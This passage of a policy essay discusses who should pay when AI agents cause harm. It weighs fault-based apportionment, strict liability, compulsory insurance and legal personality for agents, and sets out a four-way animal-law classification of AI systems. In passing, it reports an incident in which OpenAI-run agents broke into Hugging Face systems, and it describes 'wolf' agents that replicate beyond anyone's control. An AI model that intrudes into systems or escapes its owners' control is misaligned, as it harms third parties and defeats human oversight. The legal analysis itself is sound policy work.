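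An outsider who is harmed often can't tell whether the developer or the deployer was at fault. The fairest arrangement would be to let the outsider claim the whole loss from the deployer, which is usually easiest to identify, and let the deployer recover the developer's share. This works only if the deployer can get evidence of the developer's fault and its contract with the developer doesn't rule out recovery.

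*Strict liability* would go further by making a company pay for the harm its agent causes, whether or not the company was careless. The company could still save money by being careful. In the earlier data filter example, a firm that pays for every leak expects to pay 5% × 100,000 = 5,000 euros a year without the filter. With it, the firm expects to pay 1,000 euros in damages and 2,000 for the filter, which saves 2,000 euros a year. Customers get compensation for leaks in either case. The Business Times article objects that a company that tested thoroughly would face the same exposure as one that didn't, and would lose its reason to test. Both would owe the same for a given accident, but the company that tested would expect to have fewer accidents.

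The objection is stronger when a company can't pay. A start-up with 50,000 euros loses no more from a leak that costs 10 million than from one that costs 50,000, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance can solve this if insurers charge careful companies less. The October panel discussed a model based on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators must carry insurance and the whole industry contributes after a major accident.

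Insuring AI agents is difficult because many of them run on the same models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing 100,000 euros. It expects 100 claims a year, or 10 million euros. If the firms' failures are independent, the total will be close to that in most years. If all the failures come from one fault in a shared model, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000 claims, or 1 billion euros. The average is still 10 million, but an insurer with 50 million in reserve would go bankrupt in a year when the fault occurred. An industry pool or state guarantee would have to cover such a loss.

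*Legal personality* would allow victims to sue the agent itself, but that helps them only if the agent has money. If a purchasing agent held a deposit of 5,000 euros and caused a loss of 100,000, its victims could not recover the other 95,000 unless they could also sue the firm using it. Companies would have a reason to put risky work into poorly funded agents, much as some now put it into subsidiaries with few assets. A high minimum deposit would reduce this problem, but compulsory insurance does the same without creating a new kind of legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to give agents legal duties without the full rights of a person is compatible with making humans and companies pay the damages.

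Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed a scheme modelled on medieval English animal law. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. Harvard Magazine gives these examples:

| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": a city's advice chatbot | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
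| Higher risk | "Pit bull": a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | "Wolf": a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Under Weinstock's scheme, owners would pay for harm caused by the agents he likens to Pomeranians and pit bulls, and the pit bulls would need closer regulation. The law would largely tolerate foxes, unless their creators were malicious or extremely careless. Regulators would keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner, permissions and authority, much like the credentials that South and colleagues describe. For agents that nobody can trace to a human, he suggests liability similar to a corporation's, along with insurance pools or compensation funds.

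The scheme is useful because it separates danger from ownership, which a single scale of autonomy does not. But an agent can be hard to classify. Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI had built the agents, was running them and soon identified them as its own. That makes them more like an escaped pit bull, which still has an owner. Calling such agents wolves could help a developer avoid liability by arguing that it had lost control of them, which is close to the excuse that AB316 bars.

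Traditional common law also made the keeper of a domestic animal strictly liable for harm if the keeper knew that the animal was unusually dangerous. The Hawley–Murphy bill would similarly make a developer's liability depend partly on what it knew about its agent. After July 2026, OpenAI can't plausibly claim to be unaware that its agents may break into other companies' systems. An agent that is a true wolf has no keeper to sue, so its victims can recover only from a fund that developers or taxpayers have already paid into.
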